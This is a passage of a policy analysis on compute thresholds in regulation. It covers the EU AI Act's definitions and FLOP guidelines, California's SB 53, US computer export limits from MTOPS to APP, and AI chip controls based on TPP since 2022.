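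Legislators replaced a list that was easy to amend with a general definition that only a new law can change. The Act's list of delegated powers, which the European Union restated in the Digital Omnibus of 2026, doesn't include the definition, although Ojanen (2025), in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, writes that the Commission can update it by delegated act. The definition has held up so far. The Omnibus revised the definition of "safety component" but not that of "AI system", which easily covers language models and the agents that companies build on them.

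### What the proposal failed to predict

ChatGPT would have fitted the 2021 definition too. It relies on machine learning, the first group of techniques listed in the annex, and "content" was among the listed outputs. The Commission wrongly forecast how AI would be used. It assumed that each system would have an intended purpose, and that regulators could sort systems by how risky that purpose was.

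The developer of a résumé-screening program can state its purpose in the instructions, but OpenAI can't do the same for a model that customers use to screen résumés, write code and draft contracts. Under the proposal, a company that turned the model into a hiring tool would have had the main duties, even though it hadn't trained the model and might know little about the training data. Nobody would have had to assess dangers that come from the model's general abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon.

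The proposal's flexible provisions couldn't solve the problem of a product sold without any particular use. Adding a technique to the annex would have achieved nothing, because the annex already covered language models. The Commission could also add to the list of high-risk uses, but Ojanen points out that a new use had to fall within an area already on the list, such as education or law enforcement. Even without that restriction, a longer list of uses wouldn't have helped with a product that had no particular use.

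Legislators had to write a new chapter on general-purpose models. It requires developers to document their models, summarize the training content and follow copyright law, and it adds stricter duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023 that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The original design took that approach, but it did not provide for models that developers sell without an application.

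The EU was lucky that ChatGPT came out while legislators were still negotiating the Act, 19 months after the proposal. If they had finished in early 2022, they would have needed to amend it almost at once. They later needed a new law to extend the Act's list of banned practices, which the Commission can't change either. After "nudification" apps spread, the new law banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, nearly two and a half years after the Act's publication.

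### The numbers in the 2025 guidelines

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Its articles don't specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. A recital suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data.

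In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) established a presumption that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. The Commission thought it infeasible to list the abilities a general-purpose model must have. It chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that developers can easily estimate.

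To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, most with between one and four billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold doesn't match the recital exactly. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23 because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens of data, while a model with 600 million parameters exceeds it because it trained on 36 trillion tokens. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold during the public consultation but raised it after deciding that some of its example models, which noncommercial groups had trained for research, weren't representative.

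The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 still counts. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. On the guidelines' own assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10^23 FLOP of training in under two and a half days. As training becomes more efficient, a growing number of versatile models will fall below the threshold, and the Commission will have to rely more on a provision meant for exceptional cases.

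### When a modified model counts as new

Many European companies adapt models that others have built. According to the Act's recitals, this can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when. Under the guidelines, a company presumably becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

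For example, suppose a company adapts one of the Commission's eight models, which has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token gives these figures:

- **Original training:** 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion = 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **Limit for modifications:** one third of that, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- **Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens of legal documents:** 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 0.3% of the original.

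The company is far below the limit, and would have to train the model on about 12 trillion tokens to reach it. If it couldn't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens. The test can therefore be stricter for a developer's customers when the developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used.

A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the stricter duties. The European Commission acknowledged that few modifications might currently cross the limit and called the test "primarily forward-looking".

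For the largest models, the test is very permissive. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 to modify it without reaching a third. The Act would presume that a model trained from scratch with that much compute had systemic risk. Compute is also a poor measure of what a modification does, since removing a model's safety training can take very little. The Commission could still treat such a model as new, with little warning to a company that relied on the one-third figure, because its underlying criterion is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

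Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, stresses that the test applies only to outside companies. Anything the original developer does after the large pre-training run counts as work on the same model. DeepSeek-R1 is therefore legally the same model as DeepSeek-V3, but another company that trained V3 heavily enough would create a new one. Heavier reinforcement learning by the original developers won't by itself increase the number of models under EU law. This loophole is limited because developers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing them throughout their lifecycle.

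### The American definition and newer systems

Under California's SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training, is a frontier model only if it is also a foundation model. A foundation model must be trained on broad data and designed for general output.

California's requirement of broad data describes how developers build models today. The European Parliament's 2023 draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, similarly defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale". The final EU definition mentions large-scale training only as an example, so it would cover a model that became versatile in some other way, perhaps through practice in simulated environments. In California, the developer of such a model could argue that it had never built a foundation model. The risk is small while every leading developer starts with broad data, but California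 could have avoided it by leaving out the requirement.

Several newer kinds of AI already test the definitions:

| System | California's frontier definition | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent (a model with tools) | Covers the model if it is above 10^26 operations; tools add nothing to the count | Covers the agent as an AI system, and the model separately if it is general-purpose |
| Several models working together, each below the compute threshold | Covers none of them | Covers the combination as an AI system; adds up their training compute only if the developer merges their parameters |
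| A system whose developer keeps training the model during use | Adds the extra training to the count | Adds the extra training to the count, but treats it as the same model |
| A system that improves by saving notes or code for later use | Leaves the count unchanged | Covers it as an AI system, but leaves the model's count unchanged |

Counting later training toward the threshold works well for models that keep learning through training. If a developer released a model at 9 × 10^25 operations and spent another 10^24 a month training it on users' feedback, it would become a frontier model after ten months. If the system instead stored useful procedures in a file, it might improve just as much without getting closer to the threshold.

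The definition also doesn't cover groups of models. Hooker raised this problem in 2024, and it matters more as companies deploy agents that work together. A law could require tests of what the whole system can do, but a regulator would then have to decide which combinations to test.

The EU AI Act has broader coverage but often little effect, because it imposes few duties unless a system's use is high-risk or otherwise regulated. The Act anticipates systems that learn, and *Recital 12* explains "adaptiveness" as self-learning that lets a system change while in use. For a high-risk system, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment, or if it alters the system's purpose. Providers can therefore plan for learning, but the more a system can learn, the less they can specify in advance about how it will behave.

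The EU definition has its own gap for models that a developer does not release. It excludes models used for research and development before release. The guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service for customers. But a model that only helped its developer do AI research would probably remain outside the rules, however capable it was.

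### Who decides what a broad definition covers

Legal scholars use the term "technology-neutral drafting" for regulating functions or effects without favoring particular techniques. A typical example is emissions trading, which rewards companies for cutting carbon emissions but doesn't tell them how. The main argument for technology-neutral drafting is that legislators are bad at predicting which technologies will succeed, so a law that doesn't name any should last longer. Ojanen credits this approach with helping the EU's 2002 telecommunications rules adapt to large changes in the industry.

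Ojanen doubts that technology neutrality is enough for AI, because some risks depend on a model's size and generality and not just on its use. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models departs from neutrality, and Ojanen argues that it made the law more durable by widening its scope. That seems right about 2023, when the Act would otherwise have been out of date before it took effect. The chapter is weaker evidence about future kinds of AI, since legislators added it after seeing the technology it covers.

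Critics of neutral drafting usually object that someone still has to decide what the broad wording means. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, note that performance-based rules can leave companies unsure which technology will comply, and that small companies have the most trouble. Ojanen objects on democratic grounds that vague provisions give power to agencies, courts and industry-led standards bodies, which may present political choices as technical ones.

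The Commission chose the 10^23 FLOP threshold, for example, after a one-month consultation. Neither Parliament nor the Council voted on it, although it largely determines whether hundreds of models are covered. The guidelines that set it don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them has to risk a fine to find out whether it is right.

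Putting the number in the Act would have given it more democratic authority but made it harder to correct. Ojanen cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm's argument that this can be an advantage, because legislatures have to reconsider specific laws when they go out of date. The ban on nudification apps supports his argument to some extent, but it concerned a visible harm with few defenders. Legislators have less reason to update a technical definition quickly.

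Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), suggests combining abstract laws with more concrete rules that officials evaluate periodically. The EU's treatment of general-purpose models comes close, since the Act defines them broadly and the guidelines give a number. But the guidelines have no review schedule, and the Commission has promised to review them only when necessary.

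A list of techniques can still be useful for narrower purposes. In 2026, the European Union added one to the Act to specify which kinds of AI each independent assessment body is qualified to check. The list includes symbolic AI, several types of machine learning, generative AI, and a category for other emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The Commission can amend it by delegated act. Naming techniques makes sense here because someone who can assess an expert system may not know how to test a language model, and leaving a technique off the list doesn't exempt any product from the law.

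## Performance limits on computer exports before 2022

Export controls on computers are the longest record of a government revising a numerical limit to keep up with advances in computing. In 1991, the United States set a speed above which computers could be exported only with special safeguards, and it revised its limits seven times from 1993 to January 2002. Unlike AI training thresholds, these limits applied to a machine's speed, but officials also had to forecast how soon a worrying amount of computing power would become common.

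In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed to jointly control exports of the fastest computers, which helped with nuclear weapons design, code-breaking and antisubmarine warfare. To separate these machines from the ones that anyone could buy, the two countries kept a list of the ten or so fastest models for seven years. They replaced the list in 1991 with a limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments.

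### What MTOPS measured

MTOPS is the unit of a rating called composite theoretical performance. To calculate the rating, an exporter took the peak speed of each computing element in a machine, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the element handled, and combined the results. The rating depended only on hardware, so an official could check it without running any software. One MTOPS was roughly a million floating-point operations per second, although the rating also counted other arithmetic. Intel's 386, a personal computer chip of the 1980s, was rated at about 6 MTOPS.

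The rating left out memory and the speed of the connections between processors, so two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in what a weapons designer could do with them. Goodman and colleagues cite a NASA test in which slightly over half of a set of standard programs were too big to run on any of the workstations tested, whatever their theoretical speed.

The limit of 195 MTOPS soon covered machines it was not meant to restrict. By early 1993, Silicon Graphics was building workstations that exceeded it, and an employee complained to President Clinton about this during a visit. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in February 1994, though the administration had wanted 2,000.

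### The limits from 1996 to 2002

In January 1996, the US government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes the system. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, had no license requirement. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a lower performance limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, were essentially banned.

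An exporter needed an individual license above these levels, in MTOPS:

| Announced | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August 2000) |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | No limit, after a merger with tier 1 that year | 85,000 | 85,000 |
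| January 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold in six years, doubling every 15 months on average. The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold, doubling every 11 months. Both averages include the three and a half years after January 1996, when the limits didn't change. The civilian limit then rose from 12,300 to 190,000 in 30 months, doubling about every seven and a half months.

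Two other MTOPS figures are easy to confuse with the license limits. The first is the control level, above which a computer was on the control list. The United States agreed on this level with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. A rule in the Federal Register (2000) raised the control level from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in March 2000. Exporters could use a "license exception" to ship computers between the control level and the license limit without applying for a license. The second figure is a notification level that Congress created in 1997.

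The distinction caused a dispute in 2002, when the control level was 28,000 and the license limit 190,000. Commerce insisted that the American threshold still matched that of its partners, since 190,000 was only an exception. GAO replied in *Export Controls* (2002) that in practice nobody needed a license below 190,000. GAO was right about the effect on exports, but its statement that the limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1993 apparently compares 190,000 with the old supercomputer definition of 195, which was a different kind of limit.

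### Finding the lowest limit that officials could enforce

The 1996 limits relied heavily on the Stanford study. Goodman and colleagues argued that controls made sense only under three conditions: some important military problems required very fast computers, some hostile countries were able to work on those problems, and the computers had features that made them possible to control. A limit set too low would fail the last condition, because officials would be trying to track machines that had already spread everywhere. The study estimated the lowest enforceable limit roughly as follows:

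1. Rate the computers on the market in MTOPS, at the largest size to which a buyer could upgrade them without the maker's help.
2. Judge how hard each would be to track, from its physical size, age, price, ease of upgrading, number sold and use of dealers.
3. Allow two years after a model's first shipment for sales to build up and a secondhand market to form.
4. Take the most powerful machine that is by then uncontrollable, or the best one that countries such as Russia, China and India have, if that is faster.

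The study put the figure at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995 and predicted that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

It then looked for military uses just above that level. One group, which included processing radar images, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. A limit just below 7,000 would therefore allow few military uses beyond those that could no longer be prevented. Better software also tended to reduce the computing needed for a given use, as it does with AI models today.

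The government set the limit at 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3. By the study's forecast, this limit would be out of date in 1997, and Goodman and colleagues urged a review at least every 12 months. The Department of Commerce traces the policy of periodic reviews to a decision by President Clinton in 1993, but the limit stayed at 7,000 until July 1999.

The study's long-range prediction of 16,000 MTOPS held up fairly well for single machines. In February 2000, the administration judged that computers of up to 12,500 MTOPS were widely available, and it allowed exports of computers of up to 20,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in tier 3 countries without a license.

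It is less clear whether those machines were really uncontrollable. GAO objected in 1998 that the study offered no empirical evidence that they were. The study never calculated what tracking would cost, and its estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. That doesn't refute the study, which was mostly concerned with American machines being diverted through dealers and resale. But the agencies GAO asked had no evidence that exported computers had been illegally upgraded.

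Officials also couldn't explain the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS, which was less than half the level the study described as enforceable. The study was supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but it covered only American uses because the government didn't collect the necessary data.

### Congress's notice period

After the 1996 changes, exporters shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licenses in under two years, and another 17 went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in November 1997 with a defense authorization act that made the limits harder to raise.

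Under the act, exporters had to tell Commerce about every planned sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. To raise this threshold, the president had to send Congress a report and then wait 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers abroad, all their significant military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

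The waiting period Congress required was too long for the industry's pace. In 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, about the length of the waiting period itself. The military limit of 12,500 MTOPS, announced in February 2000, took effect on August 14, and that same month the president announced that it would rise to 28,000. According to Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002), the waiting period kept the August changes from taking full effect until the next fiscal year. In the meantime, a civilian buyer in China could get a 20,000-MTOPS machine without a license, but the seller still had to notify Commerce first.

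If the limit doubles every 15 months, a six-month delay leaves it only about a quarter too low. The limits fell further out of date than that in the three and a half years before July 1999, and the act didn't exist for nearly two of those years. Congress later shortened the delay to 60 days.

### The evidence for the later increases

Congress required reports justifying each increase in the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) found that the July 1999 limits roughly matched the performance of computers expected a year later. Intel's forthcoming Pentium III Xeon chips would give 6,250 MTOPS in a four-processor computer and 12,251 in an eight-processor one, against limits of 6,500 and 12,300. The forecast was modest and had a clear basis, but the president's report didn't define its key terms, and it discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry instead of the effect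 on national security. In its testimony *Export Controls* (2001), GAO also judged the January 2001 increase inadequately justified.

The forecast behind the 190,000 limit was much worse. The president's report of December 2001 predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as makers of these servers. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was producing one. A market research firm had no record of any shipments in the first quarter. Some of the other companies planned such servers for 2003 or later, and some had no plans because they saw no software or customers for them.

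Officials had taken the prediction from industry representatives, who said that these servers would be sold in large numbers and that foreign competitors would win those sales if the limit stayed. Commerce could have checked this with a formal study of foreign availability, but senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for one. The department's own records, however, showed little demand, with only 16 license applications in 2001 for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

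The choice of machine also explains much of the increase. The July 1999 limit corresponds to eight processors at about 1,500 MTOPS each, and the 2002 limit to 32 processors at about 5,900 each. Faster processors account for a factor of about four. Another factor of four comes from treating a 32-processor server as an ordinary product, so the limits rose more than the technology improved. Treating the server this way was a judgment about the market, and it was premature in 2002.

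### Clusters of ordinary computers

All the limits applied to individual machines, but a buyer could connect many small computers to share the work. Goodman and colleagues considered such clusters in 1995 but excluded them when calculating their limit. Connections at the time were slow, so clusters suited only problems that split into nearly independent parts, and the MTOPS formula could not rate a network.

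A Commerce advisory committee reported that by May 1999 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The license limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 was then 7,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that the controls were ineffective, because a country could exceed any of the limits with computers that needed no license. It quotes the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's warning that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

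When GAO criticized the 190,000 limit two years later, Commerce quoted this conclusion back to it. The State Department agreed that the president's report had gaps but thought they made little difference, because clusters could do the vast majority of weapons work, though sometimes a little more slowly. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to operate, and that the new limit let buyers avoid these problems. The Defense Department was divided. An internal study from October 2001 found that clusters didn't match the overall performance of commercial machines, while other officials thought clusters had made all the controls pointless.

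Both sides had a point, because a limit can burden a buyer even if it can't stop them. That burden was the argument for keeping a limit, and the president's report should have either made that argument or rejected it. The report left clusters to a later review.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2006, the government had abandoned MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had come to perform very quickly. The formula could therefore overstate these processors' scientific value by a factor of two. It also did not distinguish them from vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and came closer to their theoretical speed on real problems.

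The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, a rough estimate of how the two compared in practice. The license limit for tier 3 became 0.75 WT.

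The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through the example of a Cray XT3, a supercomputer made from ordinary AMD processors:

- **One processor:** 2.6 billion cycles per second × 2 operations per cycle = 0.0052 trillion operations per second.
- **With the weight:** 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.00156 WT.
- **A machine with 1,024 processors:** 0.00156 × 1,024 = 1.6 WT, about twice the limit.

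If a buyer connected the same 1,024 processors by Ethernet, in 256 servers of four processors each, the rating would be 0.00624 WT, because APP counts only the fastest server in a cluster with standard connections. In adopting the new measure, the bureau accepted that officials couldn't control such clusters, and it acknowledged that Chinese ones already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

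The change also raised the limit to 0.75 WT, which for ordinary processors is 2.5 trillion operations per second. By a rough conversion, that is 13 to 26 times the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS, which the government had set a little over four years earlier.

In 2002, the State Department told GAO that the other Wassenaar members would not accept a measure based on weighted floating-point speed. In December 2005, the members unanimously adopted such a measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). They agreed to raise its limit in December 2009, but the president's report on the change didn't reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

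APP had a blind spot that mattered more later. A chip that can't do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it performs the 16-bit operations common in AI training. (TPP, the measure in the current chip controls, counts short operations too.)

### What regular revision achieved

Raising the limits freed a growing industry from paperwork on computers that it sold by the thousand, and let officials spend more time on the riskiest sales. The Commerce Department approved 395 licenses for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Of the 4,092 such computers that the government approved for export to tier 3 countries from November 1997 to August 1999, only 141 needed a license.

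Revising the limits did less for national security, because officials based each new limit on the computers companies were about to sell. They never established which military uses each increase would allow. By 2002, computers at or below the new limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs, and Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and their ability to enforce it. Enforcement was weak even for the computers officials still tracked. More than 700 required checks on computers in China had not been done, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

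Raising the limit also left open whether any limit was still worthwhile. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found that the controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding extremely important military uses that a hostile country would probably pursue effectively and that would be severely held back without a level of computing power that officials could control. By late 2001, most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computer hardware. The United States refused, partly because the 1997 act required it to use MTOPS, and asked them to raise the limit to 190,000 instead.

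## Performance limits on AI chip exports since 2022

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". For computing, this meant no longer raising the limit as companies brought out faster machines, as officials had done when it was measured in MTOPS. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department set a limit for AI chips, with no schedule for raising it.

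### The two tests of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if the chip met two criteria. The first was a processing speed of at least 4,800, on essentially the measure now called total processing performance (TPP). The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's A100 met both, with a processing speed of 4,992 and a data transfer rate of 600 GB/s.

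The second test made some sense for training, because developers split large models across thousands of chips that constantly share results. But the rule restricted only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it also slowed the links on its next flagship, the H100, to make the H800, which kept the H100's speed at AI calculations, more than three times the A100's.

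Engineers could work around slow links by having the chips exchange less data, or exchange it while computing. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, all of which it could have bought legally.

### TPP and performance density

The October 2023 rule, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the transfer-speed test and based the controls on two quantities:

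- **TPP** = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation
- **Performance density** = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters

If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest result for any of them. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that density was meant to stop buyers from matching one restricted chip with several smaller ones. For example, a chip with a third of an A100's silicon and a third of its speed would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density as the A100.

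The rule sorted chips into two tiers. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* describes the upper one, and Export Compliance Daily gives the figures for the lower one:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

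Exporters could ship lower-tier chips to China if they notified the government first and it didn't object. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 needs at least 1,500 square millimeters of silicon to have a density of 1.6 or less, but manufacturers can't make a single piece much larger than 850 square millimeters. The control threshold for data center chips made in one piece had therefore dropped from a TPP of 4,800 to 2,400 or less.

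Nvidia's specifications give these results for three of its chips:

- **A100:** 312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP. Divided by 826 square millimeters, the density is 6.0.
- **H100:** 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP. Divided by 814, the density is 19.4.
- **H20:** 148 × 16 = 2,368 TPP. Divided by 814, the density is 2.9.

(Nvidia often advertises twice the H100's speed, on the assumption that the chip can skip half of the calculations. The rule uses the ordinary figure.)

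Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. The chip's TPP is 2,368, below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its performance density is too low to meet the test that applies from a TPP of 1,600. Because the bureau had dropped the transfer-speed test, Nvidia could also give the H20 links of 900 GB/s, more than twice as fast as the H800's.

### What a fixed limit predicts

If American chips keep improving, a fixed limit becomes more restrictive over time, because a Chinese buyer needs more and more permitted chips to match one of the best American ones. The A100, from 2020, had a TPP barely above the limit of 4,800. The H100 was at 3.3 times the limit, and Nvidia's B200, which reached customers around the start of 2025, is at 7.5 times, with a TPP of 36,000. From the A100 to the B200, TPP grew about 50% a year.

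The limits rest on an implicit forecast that this growing gap in TPP will become a growing gap in what the two countries can do with AI. The forecast holds only if buyers can't make up the difference in other ways, such as by using chips with fast memory, buying more chips, or making good ones at home. By the end of 2026, all three had weakened it to different degrees.

### Memory bandwidth and the H20

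TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. When a language model writes an answer, the chip's speed often depends on this rate, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, higher than the standard H100's 3,350 GB/s.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, a chip serving one user must read 70 gigabytes to generate each token. Memory speed therefore limits the H20 to about 57 tokens a second and the H100 to about 48. The H20 loses this advantage when serving many users at once, because a chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens. It reaches that limit at around 37 simultaneous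 users, while the H100 can generate nearly seven times as many tokens a second before reaching its own. These are theoretical maximums, and they leave out the memory that long conversations need, where the H20's larger capacity helps.

The H20 was thus poor for pre-training but good for many uses of trained models. The bureau had focused mainly on training. In 2023 it justified the lower tier by saying that such chips were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. After reasoning models arrived in late 2024, generating answers took up a much larger share of AI computation, in training as well as in use. This shift made the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under a limit, more valuable than its TPP implied.

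The government responded in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia and left the published TPP limits unchanged. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The company took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August it agreed to do so in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

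Officials can close a gap in the rules within days by sending a letter, without public comment. But Nvidia had followed the 2023 rule exactly, and companies that plan products years ahead can't rely on a published limit if officials can override it for an individual chip.

### Buying more chips

The most obvious way to make up for slower chips is to use more of them. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s working for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, or about 195,000 H20s under the same conditions. Using that many more chips adds seriously to the cost, power use and engineering difficulty, but Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024, in principle enough for several such runs.

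Matching the total computing power of American companies that way would be much harder. A million H20s have the combined TPP of about 150,000 H100s, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone in 2025. The fixed limit was much better at preserving a lead in total computing power than at preventing any particular training run.

Performance limits on each chip also can't control how many chips pass through other countries. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which also covered exports of model weights, tried to address this by capping the total TPP that most countries could import. It left the United States and 18 close allies largely unrestricted and kept the existing controls on China and other arms-embargoed countries. Each other country could import up to 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. Small orders didn't count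 toward the quota.

Approved companies from the middle group could buy more. Their allowance in each country was to rise from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to about 320,000 at the end of 2027, or about 1.8-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that sales of AI computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had stayed on that trend, these companies' maximum share of the world's new computing power would have shrunk. A quota set three years ahead depends heavily on the forecast of total supply. The rule gave no formula for years after 2027.

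Commerce abandoned the rule before the quotas applied, arguing that it burdened companies and insulted dozens of friendly governments by treating them as second-tier. The problem the rule addressed has persisted. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (November 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Because those chips never enter China, their TPP alone can't determine whether renting them is allowed.

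Commerce has since returned to restricting chip sales by location, though more narrowly. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), an interim rule from November restricts sales to third-party data centers in arms-embargoed countries and requires licenses for five more countries.

### Chips that China makes itself

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of about 12,500, more than five times the H20's and over two and a half times the 2022 limit. The fixed limit was therefore already well below the single-chip speed a Chinese company could offer.

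Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At 12,500 TPP each, 200,000 chips would total 2.5 billion TPP, about as much as a million H20s. That could replace roughly one year of H20 sales, but it was far less than the supply available to American companies. TPP also doesn't account for Huawei's less mature software.

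Chinese buyers' behavior in 2026 is perhaps better evidence than chip specifications. If domestic chips were good and plentiful enough, companies would have little reason to rent Nvidia chips abroad or smuggle them in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators on December 3 that smuggling was happening. Nvidia also earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips. Chinese manufacturers have therefore weakened the forecast but not yet disproved it.

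Congress seems unsure of the facts about Chinese AI chips. One amendment to the annual defense bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require an assessment of AI chips from the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, covering their processing power, memory bandwidth, manufacturing cost and yield (the share of chips that work).

### A higher limit for the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD its MI325X, both much stronger chips, in return for 25% of the proceeds, according to JD Supra. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

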